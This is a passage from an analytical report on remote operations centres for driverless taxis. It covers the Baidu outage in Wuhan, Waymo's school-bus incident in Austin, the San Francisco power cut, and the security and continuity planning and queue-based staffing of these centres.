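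A lost connection is the better supported explanation. One car played an automated message giving a "network issue" as the cause, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. But this evidence is indirect, and the message may have been recorded for ordinary faults and might play whatever the cause.

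The remedy depends on which account is true. If the cars lost their connection, Baidu needs to change what they do without one. Stopping in the lane is simple to build and may be acceptable for one car in a quiet street, but if every car is programmed to do it, a single fault in the cloud can block a city's ring roads. If engineers sent a command, the cars carried it out correctly, and the problem was that one command could reach so many of them at once. Testing it on three parked cars first would have exposed the mistake. Either way, the cars stopped in live traffic when they should have pulled over.

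It is also unclear why passengers couldn't get through. The emergency button may have depended on the same failed systems, or too many people may have pressed it at once. Separate equipment would solve only the first problem.

The authorities treated the stoppage as an industry-wide problem. They suspended new permits for driverless vehicles across the country, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, and resumed issuing them only after a safety review that finished in late June. Apollo Go was taking bookings again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August. Ifeng reported that the final draft of a mandatory national standard would require a driving system to manage by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Aurora, Zoox and others already say their vehicles can do this. The Wuhan stoppage suggests that regulators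 should ask companies to demonstrate it with the whole fleet disconnected, as well as with one vehicle on a test track.

The trouble in Wuhan seems to have started inside the company running the fleet, unlike in San Francisco three months earlier, when a blackout stranded Waymo's taxis.

### Losing a whole centre

A centre may have to be evacuated even when the vehicles and the network are working normally. Zoox gives a fire drill as its example of why it has several centres in the United States. It monitors how busy the staff are at each one, and can transfer sessions to another centre, call in more people or put fewer taxis on the road. Waymo has four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and reassigns work automatically if one goes down. Tesla's centre in Palo Alto backs up the one in Austin.

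A second site is useful only if the people there can take on the extra work. If Waymo's 70 or so assistants were spread evenly and one site failed, those at the other three would each have a third more work until reinforcements logged on. The Event Response Team works only in the United States, so Waymo's two American sites have to cover for each other. In March 2026, May Mobility and Motional each described a single location, in Ann Arbor and Las Vegas respectively. Because their fleets are small, they may reasonably suspend service if that site fails, provided the vehicles can park themselves.

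None of these arrangements would have helped much in Wuhan if the fault was in the cloud. If four operations centres connect to the vehicles through the same servers, a server failure affects all four. To survive the loss of either a centre or its servers, a company needs to duplicate both and check that the copies don't share a hidden weakness, such as the same faulty software update.

Rudin and colleagues recommend that each centre write a continuity plan, which sets out how essential work carries on during a disruption. They borrow the structure from FEMA, the US federal emergency management agency. The company first prepares an alternate site, then decides when to activate the plan and move, then runs the service from there, and finally returns to normal once it's safe. Planners must also decide how long the main site can be out of action and how quickly the alternate site must be fully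 operational, since passengers may be stuck in vehicles until it is.

Moving the staff is difficult because assistants who have trained on one city's streets may have to learn another city, and perhaps different equipment, during an emergency. To help them, Rudin and colleagues suggest interactive maps, automatic summaries of recent local incidents and a briefing from experienced local staff. For cases where the staff can't move, they suggest voice loops, the shared audio channels used by controllers in space shuttle mission control. Many people could listen to a channel, but only some could speak on it. An assistant looking after three vehicles would have at least one channel for each. That could work for someone with a fixed set of vehicles, but not for a Waymo assistant who may help a different taxi every minute. Their proposal for a single channel linking all the centres is more practical.

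Continuity plans cover the disruptions that somebody thought of. For the rest, the review turns to a framework that MITRE researchers developed called TRUSTS (Transform with Resilience during Upgrades to Socio-Technical Systems), which describes five things that help an organisation cope when events don't match the plan. Suppose a server fault cuts off every taxi in one district at rush hour:

- Shared demand and deviation awareness means that teams tell each other early when something has changed. Rider support hears from stranded passengers first and alerts the fleet monitors before its own phone lines are full.
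- Response coordination means that people know who does what under strain and can share out staff and tools. A supervisor might move trained assistants to the phones, with software permissions that allow it.
- Progressive responding means acting quickly on partial information and then adjusting. The centre stops sending taxis into the district at once and narrows the restriction when the cause becomes clearer.
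- Maneuver capacity means having more than one way to do a job, such as a second phone system or a towing firm on call.
- Guided local control means that frontline staff can act within broad guidance from their leaders. The shift manager can pause the service without waiting for an executive to wake up.

The last of these may be the most valuable, because passengers in Wuhan most needed somebody with authority in the first half hour. But the framework covers high-consequence work in general, and Rudin and colleagues give no results from a vehicle centre that has used it. Companies would also probably agree with all five. A more useful test would be an unannounced exercise in which a company disconnects a site and times how long its staff take to notice, hand over the work and reach every passenger.

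### Keeping intruders out

Security engineers start by identifying what they need to protect, which they call assets, and then look for the entry points through which someone could reach them. A remote operations centre's assets include the guidance sent to vehicles, the video coming back and the staff's ability to communicate with the fleet. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers define the system, work out how someone might harm it, rate each threat by its consequences and feasibility, and then choose defences.

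In *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, applied the standard to remote assistance for trucks. It studied waypoint guidance, which leaves the driving to the truck's own system. The team drew up a hypothetical system with help from government and industry experts, then traced how an attacker might get into the truck and the control centre, both physically and over a network.

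The analysis produced more than 90 threat scenarios and 24 possible defences. The defences are mainly secure communications, checks on who is logging in, better-protected workstations and ways to keep the command channel working under attack. Ninety scenarios is a lot for a system that doesn't allow remote driving, but these are only possibilities, and one serious, easy attack would matter more than 50 far-fetched ones. The system was notional, so the analysis doesn't show whether any real company is well protected. It is most useful as a checklist for companies reviewing their own designs.

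The letters to Markey describe many of the same protections:

| Entry point | What an intruder might try to do | Defences that companies describe |
|---|---|---|
| The link | Read or alter messages between vehicle and centre | Encryption; certificates that identify both ends (Waymo, May Mobility); a private wireless network (Zoox) |
| Staff accounts and computers | Use the tools under someone else's name | Logins that need a physical device (Waymo, Tesla); tools that open only to staff certified for them (Waymo) |
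| The building | Reach a desk or take data away | Badges and a ban on personal devices (Waymo) |

These measures are sensible, but the companies are describing their own practices, and only Waymo mentioned an outside audit of its remote assistance programme that covered cybersecurity. The letters also contain less about physical access to the vehicle, which the Volpe team included and which matters because strangers are often in a driverless taxi with no staff present.

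An intruder could do far less damage through a centre that can only advise vehicles than through one that can drive them. Tesla reduces the security risk of remote driving by connecting staff to a car only when its software assigns them one. But even an advice-only centre can usually stop vehicles or close streets to them, and an intruder could use that ability to cause a traffic jam.

Security measures can reduce resilience. Rudin and colleagues advise giving sites that do the same job different hardware and software, so that an attacker who gets into one can't use the same method on all of them. But they warn that staff who relocate in an emergency struggle with unfamiliar systems. A company could get most of the benefits of both variety and familiarity by using different servers at each site but the same screens. Permissions pose a similar problem. TRUSTS calls for software that lets people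 take on different work in a crisis, whereas Waymo restricts each tool to certified staff and denies them access to the systems that control those restrictions. The answer is probably to certify enough people beforehand, though a company would have to pay for this even when there is no crisis.

Encryption and logins also don't prevent mistakes by authorised staff. If the unnamed source in the Carscoops report is right, the command that stopped Wuhan's taxis came from Baidu's own engineers, and a perfectly secure system would still have delivered it. Limiting how many moving vehicles one command can stop, and requiring a second person's approval to exceed that limit, would protect against both careless engineers and intruders with stolen passwords. The limit would need an exception for emergencies, when stopping the whole fleet quickly may be right.

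## Answering a vehicle's request for help

A request for help can go wrong at any step even when the connection between the vehicle and the operations centre works, as one did before a Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Austin.

In an easier case, a driverless shuttle comes to a large puddle after rain. The puddle reflects the buildings along the street, and the software can't determine whether something solid is lying in the road. The shuttle stops and sends a request for help. An assistant looks at the camera pictures, recognises a reflection and clears the shuttle to continue. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have timed people dealing with this scene.

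### Raising the alert

In the simplest design, the vehicle stops first and then asks for help. This suits the shuttle, because a short wait in a quiet street does little harm. Where there is time, Rudin and colleagues would prefer an early alert, as in their soft stop for trucks.

An alert can come too early as well as too late. Rudin and colleagues cite a simulation in which an experimental cockpit system warned pilots of a possible collision either six or ten minutes ahead. The pilots could change course in under a minute and resolved every conflict with either warning. They still preferred ten minutes, because they could spend up to four of them waiting to see whether the other aircraft would give way. But earlier warnings bring more false alarms. A road vehicle has seconds rather than minutes, but it can still request help too early. For example, it may interrupt an assistant about a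 delivery van just as the van drives off.

The worse failure is when a vehicle sends no alert because its software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty. In aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after faulty data from a single sensor wrongly activated flight-control software. Rudin and colleagues conclude that a vehicle needs several kinds of sensor and more than one way of raising an alert. They also suggest keeping a database of places where vehicles often have difficulty, which would prompt an assistant to watch a vehicle before it arrives at one. This would help at a junction known to be difficult, but not with a new hazard such as a puddle.

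### Giving the assistant the picture

The centre can assign each assistant a fixed set of vehicles, or it can put requests in a queue for the next free person. An assistant with a fixed set already knows roughly what each vehicle has been doing, but may be busy with one when another needs help. A queue avoids that delay, but the assistant knows nothing about the vehicle when its pictures appear.

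The operator has to understand the problem quickly from those pictures. Rudin and colleagues want the important information in one window, with a plain statement of what is wrong and, ideally, the recommended procedure beside it. Cockpit displays already show the relevant checklist when a fault occurs. In the 737 MAX crashes, alerts scattered around the cockpit added to the crews' workload and made it harder to work out what was happening.

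The German researchers built a much larger workstation, a desk with seven screens, which they describe in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024). Three screens show live video. Below them, one screen shows the vehicle's technical state, one lists requests and one shows a map. The seventh is a touchscreen on which the assistant approves a manoeuvre, sets waypoints or picks another route. Seven screens fit poorly with the advice to use one window, but the list of requests names each problem and the software suggests what kind of action to take.

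In his dissertation, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, Schrank (2026) tested two additions to the operator's screen. Highlighting relevant road users reduced collisions and mental workload, and it helped most in poor visibility. Alternative camera views had no major effect, which suggests that more video isn't necessarily better.

The highlighting result is encouraging because it concerns mistakes as well as comfort. In a real vehicle, however, the vehicle's own detection software would have to produce the highlights. If the software missed a pedestrian, it would draw no outline, and an assistant who had come to rely on outlines might look less carefully.

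### How quickly and how well people answer

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for the assistant's grasp of the scene. It consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For the puddle, the assistant has to notice the buildings and the water, realise that the water is reflecting the buildings, and conclude that the road ahead is clear.

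Schrank and colleagues tested this with 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires for the job. Each dealt with the puddle, a parked vehicle blocking the lane and a closed road. They did so once with nothing else to do and twice while listening to a string of digits. In the easier version of the listening task, they had to say whether each digit matched the one before it. In the harder version, they compared it with the digit two places back. Averaged over the three scenes, the results were:

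| Measure | No extra task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time from accepting to resolving it | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The puddle scene was the quickest to resolve, taking about half a minute. The other two took 45 to 54 seconds, partly because they required more steps. Waymo's average response time of "a matter of seconds" isn't directly comparable, because answering a yes-or-no question takes less work than drawing a path on an unfamiliar touchscreen.

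Schrank and colleagues conclude that extra mental load slows assistants down, but their results only partly support this. Participants were slower with the harder listening task than with the easier one, but neither differed reliably from having no extra task. The trials without an extra task always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowing. The drop in self-rated awareness is clearer and supports the researchers' advice to give assistants few other duties. However, Rudin and colleagues point out that people who only monitor also perform worse, and that a well-chosen side task can help.

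Many more studies have timed drivers taking back control from driving automation. Rudin and colleagues cite an analysis that pooled them and found that drivers took control an average of 2.72 seconds after the alert, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Heavy traffic and complicated situations also slowed drivers down.

The causes of delay probably also apply to remote assistants, who have to scan a scene before they can act, but the 2.72-second figure does not. A driver in the car may have been half-watching the road and can feel the car moving, whereas an assistant may be seeing the street for the first time. The driver's time is also measured only until a hand or foot takes control, which can happen before the driver has understood the situation. Schrank and colleagues' participants needed more than twice as long just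 to accept a request. But a slow answer matters less than a wrong one when the vehicle has stopped, because it can wait for its assistant.

The 2024 experiment didn't count wrong answers. Self-rated awareness is a poor substitute, because someone who has misread a scene may still feel sure of it. Measuring the error rate would also have taken a far bigger experiment. The 34 participants resolved nine requests each, or 306 in all. If people are wrong once in 1,000 answers, a sample that size would probably contain no errors. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 answers in a row without a mistake.

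Studies would also need to include rare scenes in which the usual answer is wrong, and times when several vehicles request help at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 participants up to four simultaneous requests at roadworks. Only the companies handle enough real requests to measure a rare error directly.

### Acting on the answer

The vehicle can follow an answer, refuse it or act on it gradually. A shuttle cleared to cross the puddle could creep forward at walking pace and stop again if its sensors detected something solid.

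After answering, the assistant needs to know what the vehicle is doing with the answer. Suppose the assistant clears the shuttle to proceed and it doesn't move. The answer may still be on its way, the software may have rejected it, or the shuttle may be waiting for a pedestrian to cross. An assistant who can't tell might send a second instruction, which could arrive after the first has taken effect. A short status message, such as "accepted, waiting for pedestrian", would prevent this.

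Passengers also notice when a vehicle sits still. Rudin and colleagues think that passengers should ideally be unaware of the intervention, but that if they do notice it, a display or a voice should explain the pause. Under German law, the remote supervisor is expected to contact the passengers after the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop. Schrank and colleagues would rather have someone else talk to the passengers, so that the remote assistant can concentrate on the road.

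A passenger might also be able to help. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of a command-based screen for remote assistants, suggests that a passenger could describe what the cameras miss, or get out and move a branch. It also warns that passengers may be children, ill or drunk. A company could safely use a passenger's description as extra evidence, but letting passengers authorise a manoeuvre would be unwise.

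### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms (folding stop signs on the driver's side) were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no central divider. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

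An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The taxi's software sent the remote centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the taxi followed. There was no crash.

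This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, a preliminary report that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published on 3 March 2026. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate companies. Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus that morning. The taxi, though, had correctly stopped and would presumably have stayed there if the assistant had answered "Yes".

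The NTSB hasn't explained why the assistant answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or had received an old picture. Neither seems likely. Waymo allows only overseas staff to work with a foreign licence, and this assistant was in Michigan. The taxi sent its question after stopping for the bus, and the stop arms were still out when the taxi drove past, so a picture a few seconds old should have led to the same answer as a fresh one.

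The remaining explanations for the assistant's answer are an unclear view, a misreading, a slip of the hand or the question itself. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. "No" could have meant that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the software couldn't distinguish between the two. Separate questions would have taken slightly longer but made a careless answer easier to spot.

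The case is part of a larger investigation, HWY26FH007, which the NTSB opened in January after repeated violations in Austin. It later added an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by early December. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* estimated 12 to 14 months.

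The Austin violations have at least two causes, although most accounts treat them as one problem. In the autumn of 2025 the taxis were moving off by themselves. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had programmed its taxis not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the taxi drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November.

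The update made the system prioritise staying still for an active school bus over getting out of its way, but it couldn't protect against a person wrongly saying that the bus wasn't active.

The violations continued. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported 24 violations since the start of the school year, including three in December and the one on 12 January. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district had lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in early December, but the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

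In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, although that period includes the summer holidays.

The NTSB's preliminary report describes an answer from the remote centre only for the 12 January incident. To judge the update fairly, regulators need to know for each violation whether the software requested help and how the centre answered, because a count of citations doesn't distinguish software faults from mistakes made in the centre.

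### Which wrong answers a vehicle can catch

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The incident disproves that broad assurance for at least one company. It is compatible with Waymo's narrower statement that its system "can also reject" suggestions, since a system that can reject advice may still accept bad advice. Zoox wrote that its taxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The incident shows why this assurance is flawed, because a vehicle can only compare advice with what its software has worked out about reality.

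A remote assistant's errors about physical space, such as drawing a path through a parked van, are the easiest to catch because the vehicle has its own sensor data to check them against.

Errors about meaning are much harder for the software to catch. A vehicle sends a question about whether a bus's signals are active, an officer is waving traffic on or a row of cones closes the lane because its own evidence didn't settle the answer. Royal Holloway's *New research outlines the role of the remote operator* (2021) gives the example of a novelty trailer shaped like a dog, which software might label an animal even as it travels along a motorway. If an assistant confirmed that label, the software would have little basis for rejecting it.

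Some arithmetic shows how much the vehicle's own evidence matters. Let *p* be the probability, according to the software, that the signals are active before anyone answers, and let *e* be the share of such questions that assistants get wrong. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

*p* × *e* / (*p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*))

Suppose assistants get 1 answer in 1,000 wrong. If the software initially put the probability that the bus's signals were active at 50%, a "No" from the assistant cuts it to 0.1%, and driving on looks reasonable. If the initial probability was 99%, it is still 9% after a "No", and if it was 99.9%, it is still 50%. In the last two cases, a well-designed system would stay put and ask again, because even a 9% chance of passing a bus that is loading children is far too high.

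Nobody outside Waymo knows how sure the taxi's software was. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's error rate is the same for every picture. If glare hides the lights from the software, it probably hides them from the assistant too. If the assistant is wrong about 1 in 10 such pictures, and the software had put the chance of active signals at 50%, a "No" from the assistant leaves a 10% chance that the signals are active.

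A vehicle that follows a wrong answer still has some protection against a collision. Waymo told NHTSA that its taxis could detect and avoid people as usual while passing a stopped bus. That reduces the risk of hitting a child, but the taxi may have little room to brake if a child runs out from behind the bus. Waiting would have delayed the empty taxi in Austin only briefly, because a school bus soon closes its doors and retracts its stop arms. When waiting does so little harm, the software could keep the vehicle still until its own sensors confirm that the arms are in, whatever the assistant says.

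### An illustrative week

The overall risk from wrong answers depends on three factors:

wrong answers acted on = requests answered × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the vehicle misses

These numbers are illustrative because no company publishes the real ones. If assistants answer 100,000 requests a week and get 1 in 1,000 wrong, they give 100 wrong answers a week. Vehicles that catch 95% of those errors would still act on the other five.

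| Safeguard | What it changes | Effect on the five |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software that needs less help | Requests answered | Half as many requests leaves 2.5 |
| Clearer pictures, single questions, fewer side tasks | Share answered wrongly | 1 error in 2,000 leaves 2.5 |
| Better checks against sensors and maps; answers that expire | Share the vehicle misses | Catching 99% leaves 1; catching 90% leaves 10 |
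| Moving off slowly, ready to stop | None of the three | Still 5, but with less harm from each |

The vehicle's checks affect the result most, because a change of a few percentage points in their success rate multiplies or divides it. The factors also affect each other. Better driving software removes the easy requests first, so the share of wrong answers may rise among the requests that remain.

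The 95% figure can also be misleading. Of the 100 wrong answers, 95 might be paths that led into something the sensors could easily detect, and the other five might all involve school buses, police officers and cones. A company could then keep improving its obstacle checks without preventing any of those five.

For questions like those, the better safeguard is a second assistant who answers without seeing the first reply. If the second assistant repeated the first one's mistake half the time because both had the same unclear picture, two or three of the five would still get through. If 1 request in 100 were serious enough for a second opinion and each took 50 seconds, roughly the time in the German experiment, the whole fleet would need only about 14 extra hours of work a week.

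## How many staff a fleet needs, in ordinary hours and in a surge

A centre has to staff for its busiest minutes as well as its average week, because it can't carry unused staff time from a quiet Tuesday night over to a Saturday evening. Weekly workload totals don't show these peaks. When more vehicles need help than the staff can handle at once, the rest wait where they are.

### Fixed sets or a shared queue

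Giving each assistant a fixed set of vehicles takes more people than a shared queue. Rudin and colleagues explain that the workload becomes too high if one person oversees too many vehicles, so the number of assistants has to grow in step with the fleet. In return, somebody is watching each vehicle and may notice odd behaviour before the software sends a request. This benefit is limited because people's attention drifts when little is happening, and an assistant with 20 taxis at four in the morning may not be watching any of them closely.

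With a shared queue, assistants look at a vehicle only when it needs help, which keeps them busy and lets a small group support a large fleet. But no assistant watches a vehicle between requests. If a taxi drives into a flooded street without detecting the hazard, it sends no request, and the centre has to rely on its fleet monitors to notice.

Some centres could divide their staff into small teams, each sharing a queue for its own group of vehicles. A team for each city would get to know the streets, but several small queues are less efficient than one large queue.

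Remote driving needs more staff than either kind of assistance, because a driver is occupied for as long as the vehicle moves. But *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that a centre could operate with fewer remote drivers than vehicles, since a driver can switch from an idle vehicle to one that is ready to leave. Vehicles sometimes had to wait for a driver, and demand was uneven over the working day.

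### What Waymo's ratio leaves out

Waymo's February 2026 ratio of about 70 people on duty to 3,000 vehicles includes taxis that were parked or charging. The fleet was driving just over four million miles a week. If the taxis averaged 15 mph while moving, about 1,600 were moving at any one time, which is 23 for each person on duty instead of 43. The ratio at the busiest hour could be quite different, depending on whether Waymo adds staff when it has more taxis on the road.

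Keeping 70 people on duty round the clock takes about 300 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness, because each desk needs 168 hours of work a week and each person works 40. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported the 70 people on duty as 70 employees.

If the same 70 people covered the fleet Waymo had by late November, each would have 64 vehicles. Whether one person could safely handle that many depends on how often the vehicles need help, which Waymo had not disclosed when Futurism examined its February figures.

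The number of staff a fleet needs depends heavily on how often its vehicles request help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) assumes that a vehicle needs help once in 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's software disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. One person working without a pause could then serve more than 4,700 vehicles. A disengagement during testing isn't the same as a request for help, though, so the 2018 rate may be far too low for today's centres. If each vehicle needs help once an hour for 45 seconds, one person can serve only 80. Two companies with the same ratio of vehicles to staff could therefore have very different workloads.

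The ratio also covers only remote assistants. A company with plenty of them can still have too few people answering passengers or the emergency services, or too few recovery crews.

### Measuring workload or testing the whole system

Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to set the ratio of vehicles to assistants. One starts from how much work a person can handle. They cite a study of whether one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, which divided workload into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech demands. A centre could measure how much of a shift its assistants spend overloaded on any of these, then reduce the number of vehicles per person until that share is acceptable. Someone still has to decide what share is acceptable, which depends on the mistakes overloaded assistants make.

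The other method is to choose a ratio and test whether the system works at it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, lets each company propose how many commercial drones one pilot will fly, rather than setting a maximum. The company must then show that its system works at that number across 13 categories of test, including weather, flight duration and route complexity. If nothing fails, the company may operate at that ratio. A vehicle company could run similar tests of its own, adding vehicles per assistant until failures appear and then setting the ratio near that point.

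Running a centre with a shared queue near its staff's limit is risky, because waiting times rise very steeply as staff approach it. A test on ordinary days also gives little indication of how the centre would cope in a blackout. Measuring workload can show that assistants are tired, but not whether any vehicle came to harm.

Hospital studies provide some evidence that the two methods agree. In one study cited by Rudin and colleagues, which compared ratios from four to eight patients per nurse, deaths were highest and costs lowest at eight. In another, intensive-care patients' survival dropped significantly once nurses' workload passed 52 points on a standard scale, and was better below 40. Workload could therefore give a centre early warning of bad results that are too rare to count. But the comparison fits operators with fixed sets of vehicles better than those sharing a queue, because a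 nurse looks after the same patients throughout a shift.

### How long vehicles wait

A centre with a shared queue can estimate its needs in the same way as a telephone call centre. The starting point is the offered load, which is the average number of people the work would keep busy:

offered load = requests per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 320 vehicles are in service, each needs a person's answer once an hour, and each answer takes 45 seconds, or 0.0125 hours. The offered load is 320 × 0.0125 = 4, so four assistants could do all the work, but only if every request arrived just as one of them became free. Requests bunch together by chance, and four assistants would never have the spare time to catch up.

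The Erlang C formula, which Goodall applies to remote operators, gives the probability that a request has to wait. For *N* assistants and an offered load of *A*, it is:

*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where *X* = (*A*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

and *S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1) / (*N* − 1)!

The average wait, counting requests that somebody answers at once as zero, is then:

average wait = *P* × handling time / (*N* − *A*)

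For the 320 vehicles, this gives:

| Assistants | Vehicles per assistant | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | Nearly all, in time | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 64 | 55% | 25 s |
| 6 | 53 | 28% | 6 s |
| 7 | 46 | 14% | 2 s |

Increasing the number of assistants from five to seven cuts the average wait by more than 90%. Losing one of the five, for example to illness, makes the queue unmanageable, so it is dangerous to set the staffing ratio just short of the point of failure.

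By the same formula, giving each of five assistants a fixed set of 64 vehicles raises the average wait from 25 seconds to three minutes, because one assistant can have a queue while another has nothing to do. Getting back to about 25 seconds with fixed sets would take 11 assistants.

Larger operations have shorter waits for the same reason. If the fleet doubles to 640 vehicles and the staff to ten, there are still 64 vehicles per worker, but the average wait falls to about nine seconds. A small company that copied Waymo's ratio would therefore give its passengers longer waits than Waymo does, even if its vehicles needed help no more often.

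Erlang C applies only if requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate and the load is below the number of staff. Any assistant must be able to take any request, and requests must stay in the queue until someone answers them. Handling times must also follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long.

Small departures from these conditions do little harm, though independence matters most. A centre can allow for the evening rush by calculating staffing separately for each quarter of an hour, and the queue gets shorter when vehicles resolve their own problems while waiting.

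### A surge on paper

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 3,000 vehicles in service and 70 assistants on duty, and that each answer takes 45 seconds. Each assistant can answer 80 requests an hour, so together they can answer 5,600. If vehicles average one request an hour, the assistants receive 3,000 and almost nobody waits. If vehicles average three, the assistants receive 9,000 and the backlog grows by 3,400 an hour.

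The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a vehicle waiting for an answer doesn't run into new problems. Nearly 500 vehicles would be stopped in the road after ten minutes, and nearly 900 after half an hour. The number would level off at about 1,100, with each request waiting more than 11 minutes. That is more than a third of the fleet, at a centre that was only half busy before the surge.

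Such a surge must have a cause that makes many vehicles need help at once, because chance alone would not produce it. If requests were independent and averaged 3,000 an hour, the total would stay between about 2,900 and 3,100 in 19 hours out of 20.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, developed a queue model in which work arrives in batches. They had in mind a system that simulates several ways a scene might develop and asks different people about each one, so that a single uncertain vehicle creates many jobs. They compare the workload to the water in a reservoir, which rises suddenly when it rains and then drains gradually. The planner chooses a small probability and finds the number of staff for which:

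probability (jobs already in the centre + new batch > staff) ≤ chosen limit

The same approach could describe a group of taxis stopped by a single cause. If 40 of the 320 taxis in the earlier example stop together, five assistants need six minutes to answer them all, even if no other request arrives. Yet those 40 requests would hardly change the hourly average. Daw and colleagues found that batches have a pronounced effect on performance. But planners can't use their model to predict how large the batches will be, and few companies have been through enough blackouts to know.

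Goodall estimates that about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States at the 2018 rate of disengagements. He also considers the extreme case, in which every vehicle in a city needs a remote driver at once. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. Employing enough staff for all of them would be unaffordable, so the vehicles have to be able to manage without remote drivers in such a case.

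### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), both filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless passenger services.

| Time | What happened |
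|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already out |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo taxi blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning taxis to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo taxi delays by 40 minutes |
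| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless vehicles than at any other time that day |

Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a taxi also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages. This time, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation produced a backlog, and taxis waiting for answers added to the congestion.

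Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo taxis spent some time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer in situations that the company's records classed as needing outside help. KQED and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, mistaking stops for vehicles. Waymo says that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that the taxis drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the taxi. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two more taxis. But the city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved a taxi.

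SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo taxis blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. SFMTA warns that its count is too low because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of filling in reports.

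The number of dark signals doesn't by itself explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and each had taken 45 seconds, the work would have come to about 88 hours, which 70 assistants could finish in an hour and a quarter. Far fewer people may have been on duty in December than in February, or the requests may have come in a very sharp peak, taken much longer than usual or been repeated by taxis that were still stuck. The centre may also have handled its queue badly.

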